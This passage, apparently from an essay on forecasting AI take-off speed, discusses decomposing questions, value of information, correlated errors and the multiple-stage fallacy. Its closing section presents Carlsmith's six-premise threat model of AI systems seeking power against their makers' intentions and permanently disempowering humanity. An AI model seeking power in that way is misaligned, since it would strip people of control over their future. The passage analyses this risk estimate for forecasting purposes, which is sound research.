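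Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He also offered a clearer version of the question. If people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys had one, would that progress be much smoother than human progress was? Ngo leaned slightly towards no, while Shah leaned towards yes, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.

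Shah's main objection was that Ngo had missed the point of Christiano's argument. Shah imagines studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra very quickly because of it. Someone who only measured his algebra would see a sudden jump. He had been trying to learn physics, so it would be odd to explain the jump as an oversight in his study of algebra. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproduction, so it didn't bungle the creation of culture. Even if AI developers were as bad at optimising as evolution, Shah would expect smooth progress as long as they judged their systems by usefulness.

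Ngo replied that culture eventually helps reproduction greatly, so one can equally well say that evolution was pursuing reproduction badly. Shah agreed that this wasn't wrong but didn't think it helped predict what developers will do. Shah's version is probably closer to what Christiano meant, but it depends heavily on whether developers select for the right thing.

### Will AI developers overlook something as simple?

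Ngo gave only a 30% chance that humans would continually pursue all the simple but powerful ways to improve AI. If they overlook one for years and then find it, AI could improve abruptly, even though evolution and AI companies have different aims. If they continually pursue them all, useful systems will probably appear earlier and improve in smaller steps.

He gives the example of neural networks, which AI researchers largely dismissed after Minsky and Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted how much chimps could gain from culture without seeing it happen. AI developers have humans to learn from, but he points out that they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

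Past technologies give some support to Christiano. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in technology and found ten events that caused large, well-documented jumps. It chose trends that might contain jumps, so ten out of 38 isn't the normal rate. Sempere tried to estimate that rate and got 24%. Shah thought the chance should be lower for AI, perhaps as low as 5%. Even with past cases to count, the estimate depends on which ones seem similar to AI.

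Ngo doubts that other technologies are a good guide, because people design most machines directly, while a training process works out most of the details of modern AI. He gives three ways in which this could matter:

- **Computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed.** If a new idea is worth a fixed 100 units of computing power, it doubles the performance of a project that has 100 units but adds only 1% to one that has 10,000. If it doubles whatever the developer has, finding it late adds 10,000 units instead of 100. Ngo guesses that AI has moved towards the second case, but he says he is very uncertain.
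- **Developers don't understand the details of their systems.** This makes it easier to miss an important idea.
- **Training may not reward exactly what developers want.** They might train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, as happened to some extent with the language model GPT-3.

The last point is the most direct answer to Shah, because it concerns what developers select for. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar objection to Christiano. But companies can notice which of two systems customers prefer without specifying intelligence perfectly. Ngo also mentions that usefulness could grow smoothly even if developers miss big ideas, because human workers can do the parts of a job that AI can't, whereas an animal with one serious weakness may die.

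Yudkowsky thinks Christiano assumes there are no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for valuable things that few people know but others could find out. He thinks companies could spend huge sums on AI while one small team works on the approach that matters. Christiano replies that big jumps usually come from areas where little money has been spent, and that by then companies will have spent trillions on every promising approach. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if companies had spent only $100 billion on AI research in total before spending $1 trillion in a single year.

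### What language models have changed

Ngo and Yudkowsky were writing when GPT-3 was still one of the most impressive language models. The comparison with chimps and humans has since become open to question again, because AI is acquiring abilities in a very different order from animals. Chimps have good memories and social skills but little culture, whereas language models started with a huge amount of written human culture and have gained other abilities since.

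Some people think humans are so far ahead of chimps mainly because humans learn from each other. If so, language models already have most of what chimps lacked, and their fairly steady improvement suggests that AI won't repeat the human jump. A jump could still happen if models suddenly got much better at using what they have read. Others point out that culture and general reasoning seem to have emerged in humans at about the same time, and that individual scientists and inventors have contributed an enormous amount. If reasoning mattered more than culture, AI may still make a similar jump.

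In 2025 this became an argument about whether someone will discover a kind of AI much more powerful than the language model. One writer who expects this conceded that very profitable technologies are seldom overlooked for years, but gave wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat as exceptions. This is the question about overlooked ideas again, and people still answer it largely by their sense of how often ideas are overlooked.

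In 2021, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, and that the speed-up would grow from there. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a dangerous prototype whose predecessors had done little to speed up research. The METR researchers estimated that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. This fits Christiano's view better, although the estimate covers one company and he was talking about the whole field.

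Take-off could still count as fast no matter how gradually AI models improved, because Christiano's test measures only world output.

### Why four levels of argument moved Ngo so little

Ngo said his post had moved him only slightly towards a very fast take-off. A reader asked why, since Ngo had put 50% on "no" for the question about chimps and 70% on "no" for the one about developers, and the reader thought either "no" would rescue Yudkowsky's argument. The chance of at least one "no" is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%, which seems to justify a big change of mind.

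Ngo replied that there is little scope to change the original claim at the fourth level down. He becomes less confident at each level that he is arguing about the right thing, and by the fourth he has left out most of the relevant considerations.

The 85% is uncertain, partly because the calculation treats the two answers as independent, while Ngo thinks the questions are closely related. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that answering no to the chimp question supports Yudkowsky's position, which readers disputed. And because the 85% is Ngo's final estimate, it doesn't show how much his view changed. If he had already thought Christiano's reply was 80% likely to fail, the post gave him little reason to change his mind.

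But suppose he did move from 50% to 85%. The effect on his forecast depends on how strongly each claim affects the one above it. Say the chimp comparison has a 60% chance of being a good guide if Christiano's reply fails and 10% if it succeeds, and a fast take-off has a 50% chance if the comparison is a good guide and 30% if it isn't. His probability of a fast take-off then rises by 35 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.5 percentage points, from 37% to 40.5%.

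Someone who relies more on chimps might put the first pair at 90% and 10%, and the second at 80% and 20%. The same change of mind would then move the forecast by 35 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 17 points. Ngo's answer is therefore reasonable for him, but not for someone whose main reason for expecting a fast take-off is the chimp comparison. A deep sub-question matters little when the links above it are weak. This is likely, though not guaranteed, because a deeper sub-question has more links that could be weak.

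Whether developers will overlook powerful ideas also affects take-off speed directly, even if we can learn nothing about it from chimps, because finding such an idea late could cause a jump by itself. A forecaster who considers this question only at the bottom of the chain will probably give it too little weight, so it would be better to put it directly under the root question as well.

Ngo doubts that settling the whole dispute would change AI safety work much, because even Christiano expects a much faster take-off than anyone with a mainstream view does. He would rather people compared both men's views with that of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects advanced AI only to raise the economy's exponential growth rate.

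| Sub-question | Answers given | Basis | Effect on the root question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the gap between chimps and humans tell us about AI? | Yudkowsky: a lot. Christiano: not much. Pope: nothing. | The gap is well established. People judge by intuition how far it carries over to AI. | "A lot" favours fast. "Nothing" leaves the other sub-questions to decide. |
| Was evolution selecting for what makes humans powerful? | Christiano: mostly not. Yudkowsky largely agrees but thinks the human case still matters. | How natural selection works, plus an intuition about whether progress is normally smooth. | "Yes" favours fast. "No" weakens the chimp argument without showing that take-off will be slow. |
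| Would simple changes have given chimps much more culture? | Ngo: 50% yes. Shah: yes, but the target of selection matters more. | Research on how skills spread, animal altruism and an imagined breeding programme. | Ngo takes "yes" to favour Christiano. Some readers took it to favour fast. |
| Will AI developers overlook equally simple changes? | Ngo: probably, with 30% on their pursuing all of them. Christiano: unlikely where spending is high. | The history of neural networks, past jumps in technology and guesses about AI companies. | "Yes" favours fast, through the chimp argument and also directly. |

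## Which sub-question should be expanded next, and when should one stop?

A forecaster can't work through the whole tree. Even the five-level tree described earlier, with four sub-questions per question, has 4⁵ = 1,024 questions at the bottom. Answering them at two hours each would take her 2,048 hours, or about a working year, and she would still have to combine the answers. With six sub-questions per question, there would be 7,776 at the bottom. Those would take her more than seven years, and many of her early answers would be out of date by the time she finished.

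Two hours is also optimistic, since people have argued for years about just one branch, the comparison between chimps and humans. She can expand only a few sub-questions, and Christiano's *Argument, intuition, and recursion* gives no rule for choosing them when someone is thinking alone.

A sub-question is a good choice to expand next if it strongly affects the root answer, if studying it is likely to change the reasoner's mind about it, and if studying it takes little effort. A sub-question that fails badly on any of these criteria is usually a poor choice, even if it does well on the others.

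### An invented example

Imagine a forecaster who wants to know how long take-off will last by Davidson's measure, from 20% to 100% automation. She multiplies three factors:

- **Distance:** how many times computing power has to double between the two points, after allowing for better algorithms.
- **Doubling time:** how long each doubling takes at the present pace.
- **Speed-up:** what fraction of that time is left once AI helps with the research.

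Her central estimate is three years, but she is unsure about each factor. She measures that uncertainty by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the factor's natural logarithm. She uses logarithms because they add when the factors multiply, and if the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too. All the numbers here are made up, including her guesses about how much a week of study would help.

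| Factor | Variance | Share that a week of study would remove | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 0.09 | 90% | 0.081 |
| Distance | 0.64 | 10% | 0.064 |
| Speed-up | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |

She should study the speed-up, because it is quite uncertain and she can learn something about it from AI companies. The distance is by far the most uncertain factor, but a week of study would hardly narrow it, because nobody has seen an AI that can do all cognitive work. The doubling time is easy to study from the many published figures, but she already knows it fairly well.

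A week of work on the speed-up would narrow her range only modestly. The total variance is now 0.98, so she has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, or a range of 1.1 to 8.1 years. After the week, she can expect a range of about 1.2 to 7.6 years.

The best choice changes as she works. If each further week on the speed-up halves what is left, a second week would remove only 0.0625, so she should turn to the doubling time next and then to the distance. The choice also depends on how long the work takes. If she needs three weeks to get useful data from the companies, work on the speed-up would remove only about 0.042 per week, and she should start with the doubling time.

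In this example, each factor affects the answer at full strength. If the logarithm of the speed-up affected the answer at half strength, the speed-up would contribute a quarter as much variance, because variance scales with the square of the strength. With two half-strength links between a sub-question and the root, its contribution falls to a sixteenth. A sub-question several levels down therefore has to be very uncertain, or very easy to study, to be worth expanding before one near the top.

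### Information and decisions

Value of information is how much someone can expect an answer to improve a forecast, or a decision that rests on it. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, draw on decision theory from the 1960s to define it for yes-or-no questions. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when an event has a 50% chance and 0 when the outcome is certain. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is:

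H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose the root event has probability *p* now, the answer to a sub-question will be yes with probability *q*, and the root event's probability will become *p*₁ after a yes or *p*₀ after a no. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

H(*p*) − *q* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)

In the earlier example, the chance of a fast take-off is 60% if investors are late and 20% if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. The resulting forecast of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Learning that investors are late would leave the entropy unchanged, because 60% is as uncertain as 40%, while learning that they aren't would lower it to 0.72 bits. The value of information is therefore about 0.12 bits, or 13% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

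A more dramatic event would be an AI company announcing next month that its AI now does all of its research. If this would raise her forecast from 40% to 95%, but she gives it only a 2% chance, its value of information is 0.02 bits. If she chose questions only by how much the answer could change her mind, she would pick this one over the one about investors, even though it is worth about a sixth as much.

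Reducing uncertainty doesn't always help with a decision. Suppose a funder will pay for an urgent safety research programme if the chance of a fast take-off is at least 25%. The question about investors could change that decision, because an answer of no would lower the forecast to 20%. A question that could only move the forecast to 30% or 50% would make it more accurate without changing what the funder does.

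These calculations treat the answer to a sub-question as a new fact. But a forecaster who expands a sub-question by argument may learn only what follows from things she already knew. Computer scientists have a theory for this case, because a similar problem arises in programming. A chess program, for example, has to select which moves to analyse further and when to stop and play.

Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is a standard work on metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to reason about. It treats each computation as an action that takes time and is valuable because it might lead to a better choice in the outside world, so a computation that can't change the choice has no value, even if its result is interesting.

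Calculating the value of every possible series of computations would take far too long, so programs usually consider one computation at a time. This can go wrong when two computations are useful only together. Suppose the funder's forecast is 40%, and studying either of two independent questions will raise or lower it by ten percentage points. Neither question alone can change the decision, so a funder who looked only one step ahead would study neither. But if both answers lower the forecast, it falls to 20% and the funder should keep the money.

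Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants in AI governance at Open Philanthropy, has argued that one-off papers of under a hundred pages typically contribute little to our understanding of AI strategy. He says he learns more from studies that take one to five years of full-time work. For example, after five of Saif Khan's papers on how the world makes and trades computer chips, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether the work was making strategic progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that the papers supported a particular set of policies.

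A reader thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, since Khan had published short papers that others could criticise before anyone committed to a long report. Muehlhauser replied that small papers seldom combine like this unless the same person or team writes them. If he is right, a forecaster may learn less from spending a week on each of ten sub-questions than from spending ten weeks on one, even if each week, considered separately, looked like the best use of her time.

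### Changing the inputs and sharing the answers

Changing a numerical model's inputs shows what its answer depends on. Kokotajlo did this with Ajeya Cotra's model, which forecasts when AI will transform the world. He spent a few months studying her report and replacing her settings with values he found more plausible, to see which changes moved the forecast most. The largest difference between his forecast and hers came from the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI.

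He split this crux into smaller ones and wrote an essay asking whether a trillion times more computing power would be enough. He gave five examples of what developers could do with that much, so that people could argue about the question without knowing Cotra's model. He has since recommended spending ten minutes on a similar exercise with Davidson's model, changing the five or ten most important inputs one at a time.

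This method takes little effort and shows how strongly the answer depends on each input. It doesn't show whether studying an input further would settle anything. The training requirement, for example, is important but hard to study. The method also can't reveal a factor that the model leaves out. Someone else's breakdown may include that factor, and *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing a breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is much easier than building a new one.

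John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, recommends starting from several related root questions and looking for sub-questions that help with more than one of them. He thinks these sub-questions are more likely to reflect how the world works, so their answers will be easier to reuse. For example, the chance of catching covid from a particular activity is useful for far more decisions than the chance that someone who already has covid caught it from that activity.

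In the invented example, the doubling time also affects when take-off will begin. If a week of study would remove 0.081 from the variance of that forecast as well, the total reduction is 0.162, more than the 0.125 for the speed-up. This assumes that the forecaster cares equally about the two root questions. Christiano's second update, which corrects the intuition behind a guess, is another reason to prefer sub-questions that have a lot in common with others.

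### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding valuable sub-questions through interviews. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The root question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, not how fast take-off would be.

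Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The interviews took about an hour. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions.

To measure value of information, the researchers asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. These answers and the forecaster's current probability of extinction determine the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen, so they are enough for the calculation. The researchers reported the result as a percentage of the largest possible value. A score of 5% means learning whether the event happens would remove 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average.

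They compared thirteen of their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

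The best sub-question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34%, which still left about 94% of the uncertainty. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the popular questions, because people hadn't written them to be informative about extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would or should. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader questioned even the direction of some changes. The experts thought that a serious warning from a misbehaving AI would make extinction more likely, but it could also frighten governments into acting.

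The researchers used quick judgements to narrow down the 75 questions, much as a forecaster does when she looks down a list of sub-questions and decides which ones deserve more time. Careful ratings, at twenty minutes per question, would have taken each participant 25 hours, so they asked the superforecasters for snap judgements of about one minute per question. In place of the experts, they asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well.

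The snap judgements were a weak guide to the careful ratings. The researchers cut the question about large-scale deaths at this stage, but it came top after they restored it in a later survey. As a check, they also kept two low-ranked questions, chosen at random. One was about AI systems making purchases on their own. The superforecasters ranked it last among the questions for 2030, as expected, but the experts ranked it second.

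Only four to six experts rated each question, so chance may explain part of this. The colleagues also had the harder task of guessing what other people would find informative. Even so, a forecaster who gives each sub-question a minute's thought will probably miss some of the best ones.

### Choosing in advance and choosing afterwards

Two recent studies tested whether language models can pick out important sub-questions. Dai and colleagues used 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. They gave eight models the same news articles and asked each for a sub-question that would have an answer within a particular 30-day period. They compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer with that in the 24 hours after.

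Each sub-question resolves only one way, so nobody can observe how far the price would have moved if it had resolved the other way. Dai and colleagues therefore estimated the value of information of a model's sub-questions by averaging over all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random. The largest price movement in each period, which can only be identified in hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits.

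Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. More capable models tended to do better, and stronger ones have come out since, so these results are unlikely to be the limit. The measure is noisy, because other news can move a price on the same day. But the better sub-questions seemed useful. When the researchers told three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions, the Brier score of their forecasts improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

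Small differences in wording had large effects on how informative a sub-question was. One root question was whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The charges came four days later, when the market had already reacted, and it moved by only 0.002 bits. A forecaster can also pick the right topic but spend a week on a version of the question from which she learns almost nothing new.

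In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times and compared the reasoning in each pair of attempts. They counted a sub-question as a crux if two attempts made different assumptions about it and changing the assumption might have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

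The events were 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine attempts at each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about thirty attempts at each. The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped together those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the cruxes between the two lists at random and counted again.

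If the model could predict its own cruxes perfectly, the real overlap should be about as large as the shuffled one. The real overlap was 13.4% in the basketball games, against 39.2% after shuffling, and 39.9% on Metaculus, against 70.9%. For example, before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model named free throws as a possible crux, but its attempts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

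Reading a single attempt identified cruxes better than asking for them in advance. For the basketball games, predicted and actual cruxes overlapped by 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and on Metaculus the overlap was at about chance level. But a single attempt still missed many of the cruxes that appeared across several basketball forecasts. The researchers also found a gap between predicted and actual cruxes in three other model families, and it remained when they asked for more specific predictions.

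The models that made the predictions were fairly small, and on Metaculus they hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts relied on. The study also counted every crux equally, so Reber and colleagues don't know whether the models missed the most important cruxes or only minor ones.

Nobody has run the same test on people, who may know their own minds better, but a forecaster could easily try it. Before deciding which sub-questions matter, she could answer the root question quickly on five different days without looking at her earlier notes. If she assumes a long delay from regulation on two days and a short one on the other three, and her forecast changes with that assumption, regulation is a good candidate to expand. If she makes the same assumption every day, she learns less, because she may be repeating a mistake.

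### When to stop

In principle, she should stop when no further study is worth doing. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter from a book by Russell and Wefald, gives two cases in which a computation isn't worthwhile: when it takes more time than the result justifies, and when the result can't make a difference. The funder who will pay if the forecast is above 25% can therefore stop once nothing left to study could plausibly bring it below that, even if the forecast is still very uncertain.

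In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman applied this idea to medical decisions, where a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. Their program, Protos, estimates the value of further computation to decide how much effort to put into a problem, or part of one, before acting or turning to something else.

A forecaster will usually need something simpler. She can set a time limit, cap the number of levels with Christiano's counter, or stop after, say, three consecutive expansions each move her root forecast by less than two percentage points. A time limit works even if she is bad at judging what matters, but she may have to stop just before an important discovery. The three-expansion rule takes account of what she finds, but she might meet it by expanding three unimportant sub-questions.

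In the invented example, a week on each factor would reduce the total variance from 0.98 to 0.71, which still leaves a range of about 1.3 to 7 years. Four-fifths of the remaining variance comes from the distance, which she can do little about. She may well be right to stop there, but she should still report the wide range.

The weakness of all these rules is that the forecaster has to judge by intuition which of her intuitions need checking. The variances and the expected benefits of study in the example were guesses. She could study those guesses too, but then she would have to decide how long to spend on that. She can't know exactly how much an argument will change her mind without working through it.

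Overconfidence is especially hard to catch this way. Suppose she takes it for granted that chip production will keep growing throughout take-off, and so gives this a variance of zero. Studying it then appears to be worth nothing, so she never does. If the variance should be 0.3, and a week of study would remove half of it, that week would be worth 0.15, more than any of the weeks she considered.

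Experience may help less than one would hope, even in labour economics, where researchers have far more data than anyone studying take-off. A reader of *Argument, intuition, and recursion* quoted a policy analyst who had followed research on the minimum wage for almost twenty years. The analyst had strong intuitions about it but still couldn't "say in advance which margin will adjust when the wage floor is raised", that is, whether employers would cut jobs, cut hours or do something else.

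The Forecasting Research Institute's check suggests a partial remedy. Every few weeks, a forecaster could expand a sub-question picked at random from those she had decided to ignore. Before expanding any sub-question, whether picked at random or chosen deliberately, she would write down how far she expected it to move her root forecast. If the random ones move her forecast as far as the ones she chose, she is no better at choosing than chance.

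## How do errors in intuitive answers combine?

Even after expanding a few sub-questions, a forecaster relies mostly on guesses, and most of these will be somewhat wrong. Her errors may largely cancel out or build up into a much larger error in the root forecast, depending on how she combines the answers and whether the errors lean in the same direction.

### When every step has to happen

Some sub-questions form a chain of conditions that must all hold. The probability that they do is

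P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and longer chains work the same way. Every probability after the first is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened.

If five steps each have a conditional probability of 0.9, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. At 0.85 each, the chance is 0.44, and at 0.8 it is 0.33. Few people can tell by intuition whether a step's probability is 0.9 or 0.8, but here that difference changes the event from likely to unlikely.

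The result moves this far because all five steps shift together. Suppose the right figure is 0.9 for every step and the forecaster typically misses by 0.05. If her errors are independent, with some too high and others too low, her result will typically be off by about seven percentage points. If she is too low on all five steps, it will be off by about fifteen.

She can also go wrong by using ordinary probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones. Suppose AI can't take over AI research until developers have solved five problems. She thinks the problems are equally likely to be all easy or all hard. If they are easy, developers have a 95% chance of solving each one in time, and if they are hard, 45%. Each problem considered alone therefore has a 70% chance of being solved in time, and if she multiplies these ordinary probabilities, she gets 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

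But solving the first problem is evidence that the problems are easy. The second then has a 79% chance of being solved, and the next three have chances of 86%, 90% and 93%, each assuming all the earlier ones were solved. Multiplying all five chances gives 40%, which is the correct probability of solving every problem.

### When the answer is a product of quantities

Suppose a forecaster estimates the length of take-off by multiplying four quantities, and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is an error of ln 2, or about 0.69. Independent errors partly cancel, so four of them typically combine to √4 × 0.69, which is a factor of four. If all four errors are in the same direction, they combine to 4 × 0.69, which is a factor of sixteen.

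Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For *n* factors with the same typical error *s* on the logarithmic scale, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two errors, the combined error is

*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With four factors and a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about a factor of nine.

The forecaster in the earlier example had a central estimate of three years for take-off, with a range of 1.1 to 8.1 years. She assumed that her errors about the distance, the doubling time and the speed-up were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and her best guesses stay the same, the range widens to between 0.8 and 11 years. If her uncertainty also follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance of a take-off shorter than one year rises from 13% to 20%.

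The same bias can also make errors cancel, if it makes her estimate of one factor too high and another too low. She therefore has to ask both whether she has a bias and how it would affect her estimate of each factor.

### Why one person's errors lean the same way

The same rule of thumb often influences many answers. Someone who strongly feels that technology changes abruptly will probably expect AI to speed up research a lot, expect companies to adopt it quickly, and think mediocre AI is not far from excellent AI. All three answers imply a shorter take-off, so if the rule of thumb is wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction, even though they seem to be about different things.

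Christiano's second update applies a lesson from one sub-question to others. This makes errors more likely to be correlated, because a bad lesson shifts many guesses in the same direction. A forecaster who lowers all her estimates of delay after studying regulation has linked the errors in those estimates, whether or not she was right to lower them.

People also get their opinions on different sub-questions from the same sources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. He writes that he discusses the subject most with his friends and colleagues, and that they are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He expects this to bias his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

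Carlsmith's mood probably also moves several of his answers together. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on how he feels and which considerations are on his mind, and it would seldom vary that much if his six answers changed independently.

Conditional probabilities can account for links between the events, such as the five research problems all being easy. But the forecaster still has to guess each conditional probability, and those guesses can share a bias.

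### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes his account of it, which has three parts:

- **People don't condition properly.** They use ordinary probabilities for the later stages. Even people who know better don't change their minds as much when they imagine a surprise as they would if it really happened.
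- **People forget other routes.** The event may be able to happen without some of the listed stages.
- **People prefer middling probabilities.** If nobody likes to give a stage more than 80% or so, a long enough list will bring the product close to zero. Someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky's example of the first part is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gives a 1.6% chance of getting through all six. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by his existing view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump after watching him win for months.

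The third part alone can cause a large error. If an event with a 90% chance is divided into ten equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of about 99%. A reader who feels that anything over 95% is overconfident will get 60% or less for the whole event.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He says he considered other routes to revival, but none seemed likely enough to matter. He also says that he wanted cryonics to work, and that he chose the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model.

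He concedes more on the other points. He agrees that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and says this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version included so many miscellaneous ways to fail that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

Kaufman still recommends the approach. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete every step to a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many people complete each step, whereas someone forecasting take-off has to guess. Kaufman's better point is that Yudkowsky gives only two examples of failure, which can't show whether the approach usually helps or hurts. Silver's case is also weak evidence, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

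Others have replied that the product rule can't be wrong, because it is a theorem. This is right, and it limits what the accusation can prove. If a product seems too low, then at least one of the probabilities must be too low or the list must leave out a route, and a critic should be able to say which.

This can be difficult even when everyone knows about the fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten things that must happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their conditional probabilities run from 16% to 95%, and the product is 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and try to show they have avoided the usual mistakes. For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need to average about 79%, which they consider unreasonably high.

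They did change their probabilities to fit the conditions. For example, they assume that a world on its way to such AI will build chip factories much faster than today's world. But they also expect advanced AI to raise the risk of war and of strict regulation, so they give the world only a 70% chance of avoiding delay from each. Because conditional probabilities can be lower than unconditional ones, correcting for the fallacy doesn't always raise the answer.

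However, two of the lowest probabilities depend on how much computing power human-level AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that running the AI becomes as cheap as paying a person, and a 46% chance that companies then build enough chips and power stations. AI that runs this cheaply probably needs little computing power, so building enough chips and power stations for it should be considerably easier. They raised their estimate to 46% for reasons of this kind, but nobody can check whether they raised it enough.

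### The opposite mistake

A forecaster can exaggerate an event's probability by listing many routes to it. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) …

Suppose someone thinks of six ways for AI to improve abruptly, such as a neglected idea or a sudden surplus of computing power. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 47%. At 5% each it is 26%, and at 2% it is 11%. Someone reluctant to give any possibility less than 5% will therefore find an abrupt change fairly likely after listing enough far-fetched routes to it. Experiments suggest that listing possibilities separately tends to raise the total probability people assign.

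If the first three routes fail, that is some evidence that progress is generally smooth, so the other three should be considered less likely given that failure.

A plan that needs ten things to go right can fail in ten ways. Underestimating the probability that each step succeeds is the same error as overestimating the probability that it fails, so restating the steps as ways to fail, or the reverse, may show whether a probability only seemed reasonable because of the wording.

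### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's estimate is probably the best-known case of this dispute. He asks whether AI will seek power in ways its makers didn't intend and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. His premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

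| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people are still tempted to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
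| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make it 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low values, the results ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought this figure "much too low". Other critics have called the estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

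Carlsmith had anticipated that objection and lists three possible biases that are close to Yudkowsky's three parts. He accepts one of them, that his product is a lower bound because it covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He thinks the premises cover most of what worries him, because he would feel much safer if he learned that one was false.

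He also answers that using fewer premises has a drawback, because someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly may overlook how many separate things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is again about 5%. He also wrote a version about avoiding catastrophe, which gave about 95%.

If using more stages had lowered Carlsmith's estimate, his three-premise version should have given a higher number than his six-premise version. It gave a slightly lower one, 4.6% against 5.1%. But he had been thinking in terms of six premises for a long time and was trying to keep his numbers consistent, so he doesn't claim that the check does much to remove bias. A better check would be to give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the six-premise one.

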